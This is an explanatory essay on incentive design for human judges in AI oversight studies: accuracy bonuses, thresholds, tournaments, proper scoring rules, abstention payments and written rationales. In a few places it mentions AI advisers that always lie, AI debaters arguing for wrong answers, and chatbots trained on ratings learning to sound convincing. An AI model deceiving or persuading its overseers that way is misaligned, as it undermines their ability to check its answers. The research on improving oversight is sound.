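Effort can lower accuracy if it leads someone to abandon a good method. In one of the experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, people used students' grades to predict whether the students had won honours. The researchers gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. People without a bonus mostly used the formula. Those who could earn ten cents per prediction tended to rely on their own judgement and were right less often. The review reports a drop from 66% to 63% in one place and from 70% to 64% in another.

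In an experiment on rating company bonds, pay had opposite effects with and without a decision aid. The two best of the 51 participants each won a prize worth about $121 in 1997 dollars. The prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58 when people worked from the company's figures alone, but lowered it from 6.38 to 6.04 when they also had a score to guide them.

When an AI adviser is usually right, judges who work harder may catch more of its mistakes, but they may also reject more of its correct answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent effect of a bonus among 2,784 people checking AI suggestions.

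Pay can also make people persist with the wrong approach. Another experiment in the review offered prizes for solving a puzzle quickly. When people had a helpful visual clue, the prizes cut the average time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. Without the clue, people had to see an ordinary object in an unusual way, and the prizes increased the average time from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes.

Very large rewards may lower performance even in simple tasks. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments in the United States and rural India that tested this. According to Yin and colleagues' summary, very large rewards lowered performance in several tasks that mostly required intuition and simple skills. The bonuses in oversight studies are far too small for this to be a likely problem.

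### What effort does not explain

The evidence mostly fits the idea that paying for correct answers improves accuracy when extra effort produces better answers. But the fit can seem better than it is if we decide that effort helps on a task only after seeing a bonus succeed there. Ho's comparison of time and accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't use the bonus results, though it covers only four tasks.

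When Yin and colleagues gave people two tasks in a row, those whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 cents for the second task worked longer and did better than those who stayed at 4 cents. This result is hard to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' suggestion that Yin's 4-cent bonus may already have produced everyone's best effort. People seem to have treated the first bonus as the normal reward, so a study that changes its payment rule halfway through may get a different result from one that uses the new rule from the start.

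Experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it, also gave conflicting results. Enke and colleagues found that a hundredfold larger bonus did not reduce anchoring. An earlier experiment in Camerer and Hogarth's review found that prizes reduced it by about a third. The experiments used different questions, and the earlier one compared prizes with no reward. Introducing a reward makes a difference more often than increasing one.

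Differences between people can affect accuracy as much as pay does. In a passage about the Haifa data quoted by Decision Science News, median scores at different pay levels differed by at most 13 correct answers. Within the one-shekel group, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was also 13. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of practice improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the reward. A researcher with a limited budget may do better to spend it on finding better judges or giving them more practice than on a larger bonus.

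### What extra care is worth to a judge

Suppose a judge needs five more minutes of reading to get from 55% to 75% accuracy. With a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, like the one in the detective-story experiment, the extra reading raises the judge's expected pay by ten cents ($0.50 × 0.20).

At $18 an hour, five minutes of work is worth $1.50. A judge on a fixed fee who could earn that rate elsewhere would lose $1.40 by reading carefully. The judge would need a $7.50 bonus to break even.

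With an hourly wage, the judge receives the $1.50 for those five minutes anyway. This removes the reason to hurry, and the bonus adds ten cents for using the time well. But the judge earns the same wage whether or not they are thinking, so the wage can pay for slow reading as well as careful reading.

Many judges care about being right or looking competent, and won't do this calculation. It still shows that a 50-cent bonus is a weak test of whether money improves accuracy, because a larger bonus might work even if that one has no effect.

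### How a threshold changes the incentive

A threshold bonus can give a judge more reason to improve for the same maximum payment, but only if the judge has a realistic chance of reaching the threshold. Suppose a judge must get at least 80% of six verdicts right, which means at least five. If each verdict has an independent probability *p* of being correct, the chance of earning the bonus is 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶. This is 42% for a judge who is right 70% of the time and 66% for one who is right 80% of the time.

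With 30 verdicts, the judge needs 24 correct to be paid. The chance of payment is 16% at 70% accuracy and 61% at 80%. Luck matters less over a longer set, so the same gain in accuracy near the threshold raises the chance of payment more.

The table shows how much a ten-point improvement adds to the expected bonus per verdict under each of these schemes. In every case, the largest possible bonus averages $1 per verdict.

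| Improvement in accuracy | $1 for each correct verdict | $6 for at least 5 of 6 | $30 for at least 24 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 cents | 12 cents | 2 cents |
| 60% to 70% | 10 cents | 19 cents | 14 cents |
| 70% to 80% | 10 cents | 24 cents | 45 cents |
| 80% to 90% | 10 cents | 23 cents | 37 cents |

The longer set gives a strong incentive to a judge who can improve from 70% to 80% accuracy, but almost none to one who is guessing and could reach 60%. The shorter set spreads the incentive more evenly, but it also rewards luck. A judge who flips a coin would win the six-verdict bonus 11% of the time and the 30-verdict bonus less than 0.1% of the time.

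Feedback during the task can weaken a threshold bonus. If the bonus requires five correct verdicts out of six, a judge who knows they have two wrong can no longer earn it, and one who knows they have five right has already earned it. Either could click through the remaining questions without losing money. A bonus for each correct verdict avoids this problem.

In practice, the exact threshold for a bonus may not matter much. Ho and colleagues offered proofreaders a dollar for finding 25%, 75% or all of the mistakes that other workers had found. The 25% and 75% targets raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.1 and 1.2, although the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. The 100% target produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

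The wording of the target also mattered. Workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes others found did better than those who had to find "at least 5", finding 1.9 more mistakes. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the percentage target was also at most five. Workers with that target did not know how many mistakes there were and may have aimed higher to be safe.

Mason and Watts also found that a quota, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent payment for each piece. This is encouraging for threshold bonuses, although their quota rewarded the amount of work, not its accuracy.

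### A prize for the top tenth

Tournament pay concentrates the incentive on people who are already close to winning. Suppose each judge answers 30 questions, the top tenth win $10 each, and winning takes at least 27 correct answers. A judge with 60% accuracy then has about a 0.03% chance of winning, compared with 0.9% at 70% accuracy, 12% at 80% and 65% at 90%.

A judge who improves from 60% to 70% accuracy earns about 9 cents more on average, for extra effort on all 30 questions, while one who improves from 80% to 90% earns $5.25 more. The prize therefore gives the least incentive to the judges who most need to improve. If everyone tries harder, the score needed to win rises, and the average judge earns no more than before.

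In a 1958 experiment in Camerer and Hogarth's review, people did arithmetic and drawing tasks for a prize. The experiment varied the odds of winning by changing how many of them could win, and their average score depended on that number.

| Share of people who won | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 48.0 |
| 1 in 3 | 51.4 |
| 1 in 2 | 53.2 |
| 3 in 4 | 49.2 |

People did best when they had an even chance of winning, which suggests that a prize for the top tenth is too exclusive to motivate most judges. But when 51 people rated company bonds and only two could win a prize, the prize still helped those who worked without the decision aid.

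Tournaments may also encourage risky verdicts. A judge who expects nearly everyone to accept a plausible answer can win a prize only by rejecting it. Camerer and Hogarth note that economists avoid tournaments partly because of this kind of risk-taking, though they add that nobody had carefully studied whether it happens.

The differences between schemes may be smaller in practice than in these calculations. A separate review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which Camerer and Hogarth summarise, compared flat pay, payment per item, quotas, tournaments and random rewards, and found little systematic difference between them.

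### Presenting a bonus as a possible loss

A researcher can offer 50 cents for each of six correct verdicts, or give the judge $3 at the start and take back 50 cents for each mistake. For the same number of correct verdicts, both schemes pay the same amount. The marginal incentive is also the same, since raising the chance of a correct verdict from 55% to 75% adds ten cents to the judge's expected pay in either scheme.

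The second version might work better because people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount. If a judge minds losses twice as much, the prospect of losing ten cents will motivate them as much as the prospect of gaining twenty. That is still far less than the $1.50 that five minutes is worth at $18 an hour.

The experiments offer only limited support for the idea that describing money as a loss makes people more accurate. Shaw and colleagues described some of their three-cent incentives as rewards and others as punishments. Ho and colleagues report that only the punishment for disagreeing with other workers did significantly better than the control. A punishment for wrong answers did not, so describing the money as a loss wasn't enough by itself.

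Yin and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly to bonus cuts than to increases. Compared with people whose bonus stayed the same, those whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.30 picture differences between the two tasks, while those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents got worse by 0.76. This suggests that people notice when they are losing out, although a smaller bonus on the next task is different from a deduction for a mistake.

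Penalties can also be too harsh. In a forecasting experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, money improved accuracy when the scoring rule was lenient about errors but reduced it when the rule punished errors heavily, because people then experimented more with their forecasts. Camerer and Hogarth could not say how losing money compares with earning it in general, because university ethics committees strongly object to experiments in which participants lose money. A loss-framed bonus largely avoids that objection, since judges can lose only the bonus and not their base pay.

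## Can pay make judges report their confidence honestly?

An accuracy bonus pays the same for a lucky guess as for a verdict the judge was sure of. Researchers often want to tell these apart, because a verdict given at 55% confidence probably needs a second opinion and one given at 95% may not. Under some payment formulas, a judge who wants to earn as much as possible on average does best by stating their confidence honestly. But people don't always respond as the theory predicts. In one laboratory study, participants reported less honestly when the researchers showed them exactly how their pay would be calculated.

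### Why the obvious formula fails

Suppose a judge divides 100% between answers A and B, and earns one cent for each percentage point placed on the right answer. The judge thinks A has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 70% for A earns 70 cents if A is right and 30 cents if B is right, an average of 58 cents. Reporting 100% for A earns 100 cents if A is right and nothing otherwise, an average of 70 cents.

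Each point the judge moves from B to A has a 70% chance of gaining a cent and a 30% chance of losing one, so the judge should move them all. The same is true for any confidence in A above 50%. A judge who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure would both claim to be certain, and the researcher would learn from their reports only which answer they preferred.

### The quadratic rule

The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer. It is a version of the squared-error score that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

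To see why honesty pays, suppose the judge believes A is right with probability *b* but reports *r*. If A is right, the judge earns 1 − (1 − *r*)². If B is right, the judge had placed 1 − *r* on it and earns 1 − *r*². The average payment is

*b*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *b*)[1 − *r*²] = 1 − *b*(1 − *b*) − (*r* − *b*)².

The report *r* appears only in the last term, which is a square with a minus sign in front. The payment is therefore highest when that term is zero, which happens only when *r* = *b*. A formula whose payment is highest at *r* = *b* is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if, as here, every other report earns less.

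The last term also gives the cost of a false report. A judge who is 70% confident but reports 90% loses (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 of the stake on average. With a one-dollar stake, the judge earns an average of 79 cents by reporting honestly and 75 cents by exaggerating. Overstating confidence by five points lowers the average payment by a quarter of a cent.

The quadratic rule also gives judges less reason to work hard than a plain bonus with the same maximum. An honest judge who has no idea earns 75 cents, and one who reads until 90% sure earns 91 cents on average, so reading is worth 16 cents. A plain bonus of a dollar for each correct verdict would make it worth 40 cents. A researcher can restore the incentive by multiplying the quadratic payment by four and subtracting $3. Reading is then worth 64 cents, but a judge who is certain and wrong owes $3.

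### What honest rules have in common

Leonard Savage developed a general theory of paying people for their personal probabilities in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery later set out the condition that every proper rule must meet. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) restates their theorem. When a question has two possible answers, an honest judge's expected earnings can be plotted as a curve over beliefs from 0% to 100%. For a proper rule, this curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. If a judge always gives the same report, whatever they believe, their expected earnings follow a straight line that touches the curve where the report is honest. The line never rises above the curve, so a judge never expects to earn more from a false report than from an honest one.

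Many curves are convex, so there are many proper rules. Under all of them, a judge also never expects to lose by learning more before reporting, as long as learning is free. New evidence may raise or lower the judge's confidence, and on a convex curve the average of the two resulting payments is at least as high as the payment for reporting now.

### The logarithmic rule

Another strictly proper rule gives a score of log₂(*p*), which is zero for complete confidence in the right answer and negative for anything less. The expected score is *b* log₂(*r*) + (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *r*). It peaks where *b*/*r* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *r*), which again gives *r* = *b*.

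| Probability placed on the right answer | Proportional pay | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.15 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.51 | −1.74 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | −3.32 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | −6.64 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Minus infinity |

The logarithmic rule differs most from the quadratic rule when a judge is confident and wrong. Under the quadratic rule, a judge who gave the right answer a 0% chance does almost as well as one who gave it a 1% chance. The logarithmic rule's penalty has no limit, so judges should claim certainty only if they are certain.

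Scores are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A judge whose confidence is 0.7 but who reports 0.9 lowers their score by about 0.22 bits on average, compared with reporting 0.7.

A study can't collect an infinite debt from a judge, so a researcher who pays by this rule has to limit the confidence levels judges can report. For example, judges could report anything from 1% to 99% and earn a dollar plus 15 cents times their score, which keeps every payment between about zero and a dollar. But a judge who always says 50% would earn 85 cents without reading anything.

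### A proper rule with no money attached

Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule in their experiment with science-fiction stories. The 19 participants earned an hourly wage and competed only for the highest average score, with separate leaderboards for judging, arguing for right answers and arguing for wrong ones. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer.

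As judges set their probabilities, a bar graph showed the score they would get if each answer were right. They learned the correct answer after every debate. Their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue for another round. Without this penalty, a judge could have kept going until the debaters had quoted the whole story. The penalty doesn't affect honesty, because at the moment of the final report it is the same whatever the judge says.

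The penalty also determines when a judge should stop. An honest judge with belief *b* expects a score of *b* log₂(*b*) + (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *b*). The absolute value of this score is the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits. Another round lowers the score by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to reduce that uncertainty by more than 0.05 bits.

For example, suppose a judge is 80% sure and expects the next round to raise this to 90% with probability 2/3 or lower it to 60% with probability 1/3. The judge's uncertainty is 0.722 bits now and would be 0.469 bits at 90% or 0.971 bits at 60%, for an expected value of 0.636 bits. The expected reduction is about 0.086 bits, so the judge should continue. If the next round would instead move the judge to 85% or 75% with equal probability, the expected reduction would be only 0.011 bits, and the judge should stop.

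After a pilot, Michael and colleagues set the deduction at 0.05 per round, reasoning that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. A judge at 92% expects a score 0.067 higher than one at 90%, but a judge who expected to end up at 92% would already be at 92%. Any chance of becoming more confident must come with some chance of becoming less confident. If a judge at 90% has a 95% chance of rising to 92% and a 5% chance of falling to 50%, another round raises their expected score by only 0.038 bits, less than the 0.05 deducted for it.

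The penalty therefore discourages confident judges from continuing more than the researchers seem to have intended. If another round will either settle the question or reveal nothing, a judge at 50% confidence should continue when the chance of settling it is above 5%, but a judge at 95% should continue only when that chance is above 17%. Judges often stopped too early. The researchers thought this might be because another round took time and effort, but the scoring rule may also have contributed.

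### How well did the judges report?

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

The judges' stated confidence was less reliable than their verdicts. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. When judges reported more than 90% confidence, they were overconfident in every set-up, including those with GPT-4. When they reported less than 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

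Misplaced confidence lowered judges' scores substantially under this rule. A judge who reports 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by reporting 50% and stopping. The round penalties explain only about 0.2 of that −1.24. If the consultancy judges had reached the same verdicts but reported 74% confidence every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before penalties, instead of about −1.04.

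It is hard to say whether the scoring rule made these judges more honest, because all of them judged under it. No scoring rule alone corrects sincere overconfidence, though feedback and practice might.

The rule also applied only to the final report. Judges showed the debaters their current probabilities in every round, and Michael and colleagues argue that the judges had no reason to misstate these. But a judge who pretended to doubt a debater might get better evidence from them without lowering the judge's final score.

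### Why rankings can reward extreme reports

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to get a high average score, but honesty may not be the best way to come first. Suppose twenty judges each answer five questions, and the judge with the highest average score under the quadratic rule wins a prize. Each judge is 70% sure of every verdict and right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

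If all the judges report honestly, each has a 5% chance of winning. An honest judge scores 0.91 for a right answer and 0.51 for a wrong one, so no honest judge can average more than 0.91. If one judge instead reports 100% every time, that judge scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This judge beats everyone else by getting all five right, which happens 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Exaggerating more than triples the judge's chance of winning, even though it lowers their expected score from 0.79 to 0.70.

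The logarithmic rule wouldn't prevent this. The judge could report 99% and still come first 17% of the time. The large penalty for a mistake would put them at the bottom of the table, but that is no worse than finishing second if only first place matters. Once other judges notice, they have reason to exaggerate too.

Exaggerating confidence works less well over a longer series, because the judge has to stay lucky. A judge who is right 70% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of getting 20 verdicts all right. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies, about 22 per participant, and ranked everyone instead of rewarding only the winner. Their leaderboard probably gave judges less reason to exaggerate than a single prize for five questions would have. It might still have contributed to their overconfidence when they reported confidence above 90%, but there is no way to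 tell from the data whether they exaggerated or were sincerely mistaken.

Researchers can avoid the problem by making each judge's reward depend only on that judge's own score.

### Judges who dislike risk

The case for the quadratic rule assumes that judges care only about their average earnings. Many people would accept a lower average to avoid the risk of a low payment, and they can reduce that risk by reporting a confidence closer to 50%. A judge who reports 80% confidence in an answer earns 96 cents if it is right and 36 cents if it is wrong, while reporting 50% earns 75 cents either way.

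Economists often model this caution by assuming that satisfaction rises more slowly than money. If satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, a judge who is 80% sure does best by reporting about 74%. The judge would look underconfident to the researcher, but the lower report would only reflect caution about money.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, offer a remedy that pays judges in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of cash. After the judge makes a report, the researcher calculates the squared error, (1 − *p*)². A computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the judge wins the prize if the error is smaller than that number. A judge who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if their preferred answer is right and a 36% chance if it is wrong.

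The judge now either wins the prize or doesn't, with no payment in between, so anyone who prefers winning should want the highest overall chance of it. That chance follows the same formula as average pay under the quadratic rule, so an honest report maximizes it, however much the judge dislikes risk.

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), Hossain and Okui tested this on 153 students in Japan. The students saw how many balls of each colour were in an urn and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour, once under each rule. The typical error relative to the true probability (the square root of the average squared error) was 10.3 percentage points with the lottery and 13.0 with the quadratic rule. Risk-averse students tended to report chances closer to 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the lottery.

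Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) ran a similar experiment in which each person used only one of the rules. They too found that reports were more accurate with the lottery.

The lottery doesn't help if the judge has another stake in the answer. A judge who has chosen A and will receive an accuracy bonus if A is right may understate their confidence in A to insure against being wrong. *Eliciting beliefs* (2013) uses theory and an experiment to show that outside stakes and opportunities to hedge distort reports under proper scoring rules. Researchers who want both verdicts and confidence reports could pay for only one of them, chosen at random afterwards, so that the judge can't use one payment to insure the other.

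### When explaining the payments makes reports worse

The lottery-based rule became popular with experimental economists, but Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people often fail to report honestly under it. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, such as two in ten, and asked them to report that chance. Students only had to repeat the number to have the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

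All the students heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for each report they considered, while another group did not. When the true chance was not 50%, students who saw the numbers gave a false report 52.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for those who didn't see them.

The extra false reports were mostly too close to 50%. Students could see that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked, and several said afterwards that this appealed to them. When the true chance is 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time, so a false report that looks safer barely lowers the chance of winning.

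Danz and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Some students had a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning for any report. They still gave false reports 39.8% of the time when the true chance wasn't 50%, so difficulty with the arithmetic explains only part of the problem.
- Students who began without the numbers but saw their winning chances after each round became less honest. The share of false reports, including those where the true chance was 50%, rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.
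- Students who disliked risk were no more likely to give false reports than others.
- A separate group chose directly between pairs of winning chances, without reporting any probability. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

The ordinary quadratic rule had the same problem. In an online version, when the true chance wasn't 50%, people who saw the payment details gave false reports 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for those who didn't.

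Students who knew the payment details also did worse on harder estimates, which they made after seeing balls drawn from the urn. These estimates are relevant because judging a debate is much harder than repeating a known probability, and incentives might matter more when people have to think. Students with the details were again more likely to be far from the correct probability, although the difference was smaller. When the correct answer was well away from both the middle and the ends of the scale, they reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students without the details.

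Reports that are too close to 50% can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Among participants who didn't see the payment details, men rated their chance of winning a contest 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well did. Among those who saw the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A study comparing judges' confidence after debate and after consultancy could miss a real difference in the same way.

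The pull towards 50% could make overconfident judges look well calibrated. If judges feel 95% sure, report 85% to be safe and are right 85% of the time, their reports will look perfectly calibrated. But the judges would still be overconfident when they acted on their real beliefs.

### Is it better not to pay for confidence?

Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people paid for accurate beliefs gave better reports than people who weren't. Newer results are less favourable to such payments, particularly online, where oversight researchers often recruit judges. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon compared a flat fee with the lottery-based rule and another incentive scheme. The flat fee took the least time, and people who received it were no less accurate on average when reporting probabilities the researchers had given them. In *A Horserace of Methods for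 Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that the lottery-based rule produced larger errors than simply asking people, and took more time and effort.

The participants in these tasks had no particular reason to lie, but judges may have one. For example, some judges in the debates run by Parrish and colleagues wanted to look decisive. Payment could be more useful for such judges, but the errors in the urn experiments suggest that it could also distort their reports in a new way.

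One compromise is to use a proper rule and tell judges only that honest reports give them the best chance of winning, with the details available on request. Of the 60 Pittsburgh students who received this assurance alone, one asked for the details. Overall, 21.7% of reports were false with the assurance alone, 24.5% with a short verbal description of how the lottery worked, and 41.5% with the full numbers. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this solution because incentives meant to produce honesty work best here when people don't look at them closely. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), they conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports.

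One suggestion is to ask judges for less precision. A researcher can ask which answer is more likely, or whether the judge's confidence is above some cutoff, and attach a larger difference in pay to that choice.

### Paying judges to say "I don't know"

Paying judges to abstain gets them to report honestly, if roughly, how confident they are. Suppose a judge earns a dollar for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and 75 cents for skipping the question. Answering pays more on average only if the judge is more than 75% sure, so the choice to answer or skip shows whether the judge's confidence is above or below 75%. The two-round debates by Parrish and colleagues used a more detailed version, with several levels of confidence on each side of the abstention option.

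A judge can exploit the simple version by skipping everything and collecting 75% of the maximum. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a scheme that makes this less profitable. Their workers know that the task includes some gold questions but not which ones they are. Pay starts at a small sum, and the gold questions change it as follows:

- A right answer multiplies the sum by 1/*T*, where *T* is the confidence above which the researcher wants workers to answer.
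- A skipped question leaves the sum unchanged.
- A wrong answer reduces it to zero.

If *T* is one half, each right answer doubles the money and a wrong answer loses it all. For a worker who is right with probability *p*, answering multiplies the money by *p*/*T* on average. Skipping multiplies it by 1, so answering pays more on average only if *p* is greater than *T*.

Shah and Zhou prove that no other scheme both gives workers the right incentive to skip and meets a condition they call "no free lunch". Under this condition, a worker who answers at least one gold question and gets none right receives the minimum payment. The simple version breaks this condition because it pays for skipped questions even when all the answers are wrong.

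The table compares the two schemes for five gold questions, each with two possible answers. The cutoff is 75% and a judge can earn at most $5, so pay under double or nothing starts at $1.19.

| What the judge does | Average pay, double or nothing | Average pay, 75 cents per skip |
|---|---|---|
| Skips every question | $1.19 | $3.75 |
| Guesses every answer | $0.16 | $2.50 |
| Answers every question with 90% accuracy | $2.95 | $4.50 |

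Double or nothing gives judges more reason to learn the answers. Becoming 90% accurate earns $1.76 more than skipping everything, compared with 75 cents more in the simple scheme. But a judge with 90% accuracy has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in five questions and so losing everything, so a cautious judge might skip questions that the researcher would want answered. The scheme allows for a guaranteed minimum payment, which would soften the loss but not remove the temptation to skip.

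Shah and Zhou tested their approach on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in experiments covering more than 900 worker-task pairs. Error rates often fell by half or more, at the same or lower cost. Workers didn't necessarily get better at the task, since people who skip the questions they are unsure of make fewer mistakes without knowing more. Fewer errors may still be enough for a researcher who can have someone else handle the skipped questions.

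The right cutoff depends on the cost of consulting an expert and the cost of accepting a wrong answer. If passing a question to an expert costs $10 and accepting a wrong answer does $100 of damage, a judge should pass it on whenever the chance of error is above 10%, which means a cutoff of 90%. Shah and Zhou leave the choice of cutoff to the researcher.

The proof for double or nothing assumes that a worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent, which may not be true when a judge evaluates the same AI many times. Suppose a judge sees five answers from an AI adviser and thinks there is a 60% chance that it always tells the truth and a 40% chance that it always lies. The judge is only 60% sure of each answer, so under a 75% cutoff they should skip all five. But accepting all five wins $5 with 60% probability, an average of $3, while skipping them earns $1.19. Because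 the answers are right or wrong together, double or nothing encourages the judge to gamble on the adviser. The simple scheme doesn't have this flaw, since it pays for each question separately.

Paying judges to abstain also works only if they notice that they are unsure. In the film experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to an AI that was usually wrong rarely abstained, even when wrong answers cost them money. A judge whom the AI has convinced will see no reason to take the payment for abstaining.

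## Does it help to pay judges for written reasons?

Judges who have accepted a convincing falsehood may notice the error when they have to write down why they believe it. Some oversight studies therefore ask judges for a rationale, their written reasons for a verdict. In a large crowdsourcing experiment on rating web pages, requiring a short quotation with each rating raised accuracy from 65% to 80% at the same pay. There is much less evidence that paying extra for written reasons helps.

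### Requiring reasons, buying them and grading them

A researcher can require written reasons without raising the pay. Judges who are paid per verdict then earn less per minute if the writing takes them extra time. The requirement may still improve their verdicts by slowing them down and prompting them to recheck the evidence.

Paying judges extra for each written reason covers the time it takes to write, so fewer of them should quit or rush. But a judge who guesses and writes two plausible sentences earns as much as one who has read everything.

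Paying judges for the quality of their reasons solves that problem only if the grader can tell good reasons from bad ones. A grader who knows the right answer could simply pay for correct verdicts, although reading the reasons would help to separate sound judgement from luck. A grader who doesn't know the answer may reward whatever sounds right. Judges would then have an incentive to be convincing, as chatbots trained on human ratings do.

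Under any of these arrangements, a rationale can also make judges more careful, because they may have to defend it, and can help someone else check the verdict.

### A quotation with every rating

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how relevant web pages were to a search query on a four-point scale. Some workers gave only a rating, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. Both groups earned five cents per page. For each version of the task, the researchers collected five ratings of each of 700 pages and compared them with official ratings from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines.

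| | Rating only | Rating and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| Five workers combined, relevant or not | 86% | 92% |
| One worker, three grades of relevance | 47% | 64% |
| Five workers combined, three grades of relevance | 75% | 84% |

The researchers ignored the quotations when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came from asking workers for them. McDonnell and colleagues suggest two reasons. Finding a believable quotation for a random answer may take as much effort as doing the task properly, and workers may worry that somebody will check.

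Finding quotations took experienced workers surprisingly little extra time. Those who rated at least 20 pages averaged 29 seconds per page with a quotation and 27 without, so the requirement cut their earnings only from about $6.67 to $6.21 an hour. These workers supplied about half of the ratings but were only 8% of all workers. They were much slower on their first few pages, and their times fell more gradually when they had to find quotations. In an oversight study where each judge gives only a few verdicts, quotations could add considerable time.

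Whether quotations save money depends on how much they add to the price of a rating. Three ratings with quotations cost 15 cents and, when combined, were right almost 90% of the time. Five without quotations cost 25 cents and were right 86% of the time. If each rating with a quotation had cost ten cents instead of five, three would have cost 30 cents, more than the five without quotations.

In their pilot, the researchers paid ten cents for the task with quotations because they expected it to take longer. They report essentially the same pattern of results as in the main study, where the pay was equal, so the improvement evidently doesn't require extra money. However, nobody compared five cents with ten cents for the task with quotations, so it is unclear whether the extra pay made the ratings any better.

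### Did the workers think harder?

Equal pay may have affected who did the work. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that workers who expected providing quotations to be slow might have avoided the task, abandoned it or rushed. If careless workers were more likely to leave, average accuracy would rise even if no one thought harder.

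The researchers could rule out one version of this explanation, in which the quotation task attracted more experienced workers. They had lost more than half of the data, but found no noticeable sign of this in the rest. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among workers who had done fewer than 20 tasks, and from 63.0% to 78.5% among the others. This comparison can't show whether careful newcomers had replaced careless ones.

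Kutlu and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers with less encouraging results. Drapeau and colleagues asked workers to justify their answers, then showed them an argument for the opposite answer and let them reconsider. This generally raised accuracy, but spending the same money on more workers raised it further. Chang and colleagues found that asking people to justify their image labels did not, by itself, make the labels more accurate.

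Both of those experiments let workers explain themselves in their own words. Asking for a quotation may work better because the worker has to find a suitable passage, whereas someone who has barely looked at the material can still write a general explanation. Similarly, a debate judge could identify the piece of evidence that settled the question. The cost of free-form reasons is also harder to predict.

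### Letting someone else check

McDonnell and colleagues also tested a version of the task in which new workers saw an earlier worker's rating and quotation. The new workers could accept or change the rating, but had to explain their decision. In one example, the first worker had rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but had quoted a passage about rescue dogs that needed homes. The second worker noticed the contradiction and changed the rating.

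Reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones. When the researchers used one reviewer and counted every disagreement as "not relevant", accuracy was 85%. With four reviewers, it was 96%. No group of reviewers saw the ratings without the quotations, so some of this benefit may have come from the second look alone.

The researchers also tried discarding ratings whose quotations didn't resemble anyone else's, which raised the combined accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. But the same filter lowered accuracy in a larger project with about 25,000 ratings, described in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018). This is a reason for caution about paying judges for rationales that match those of other judges, a simple form of payment by comparison with peers.

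### Having to answer for a verdict

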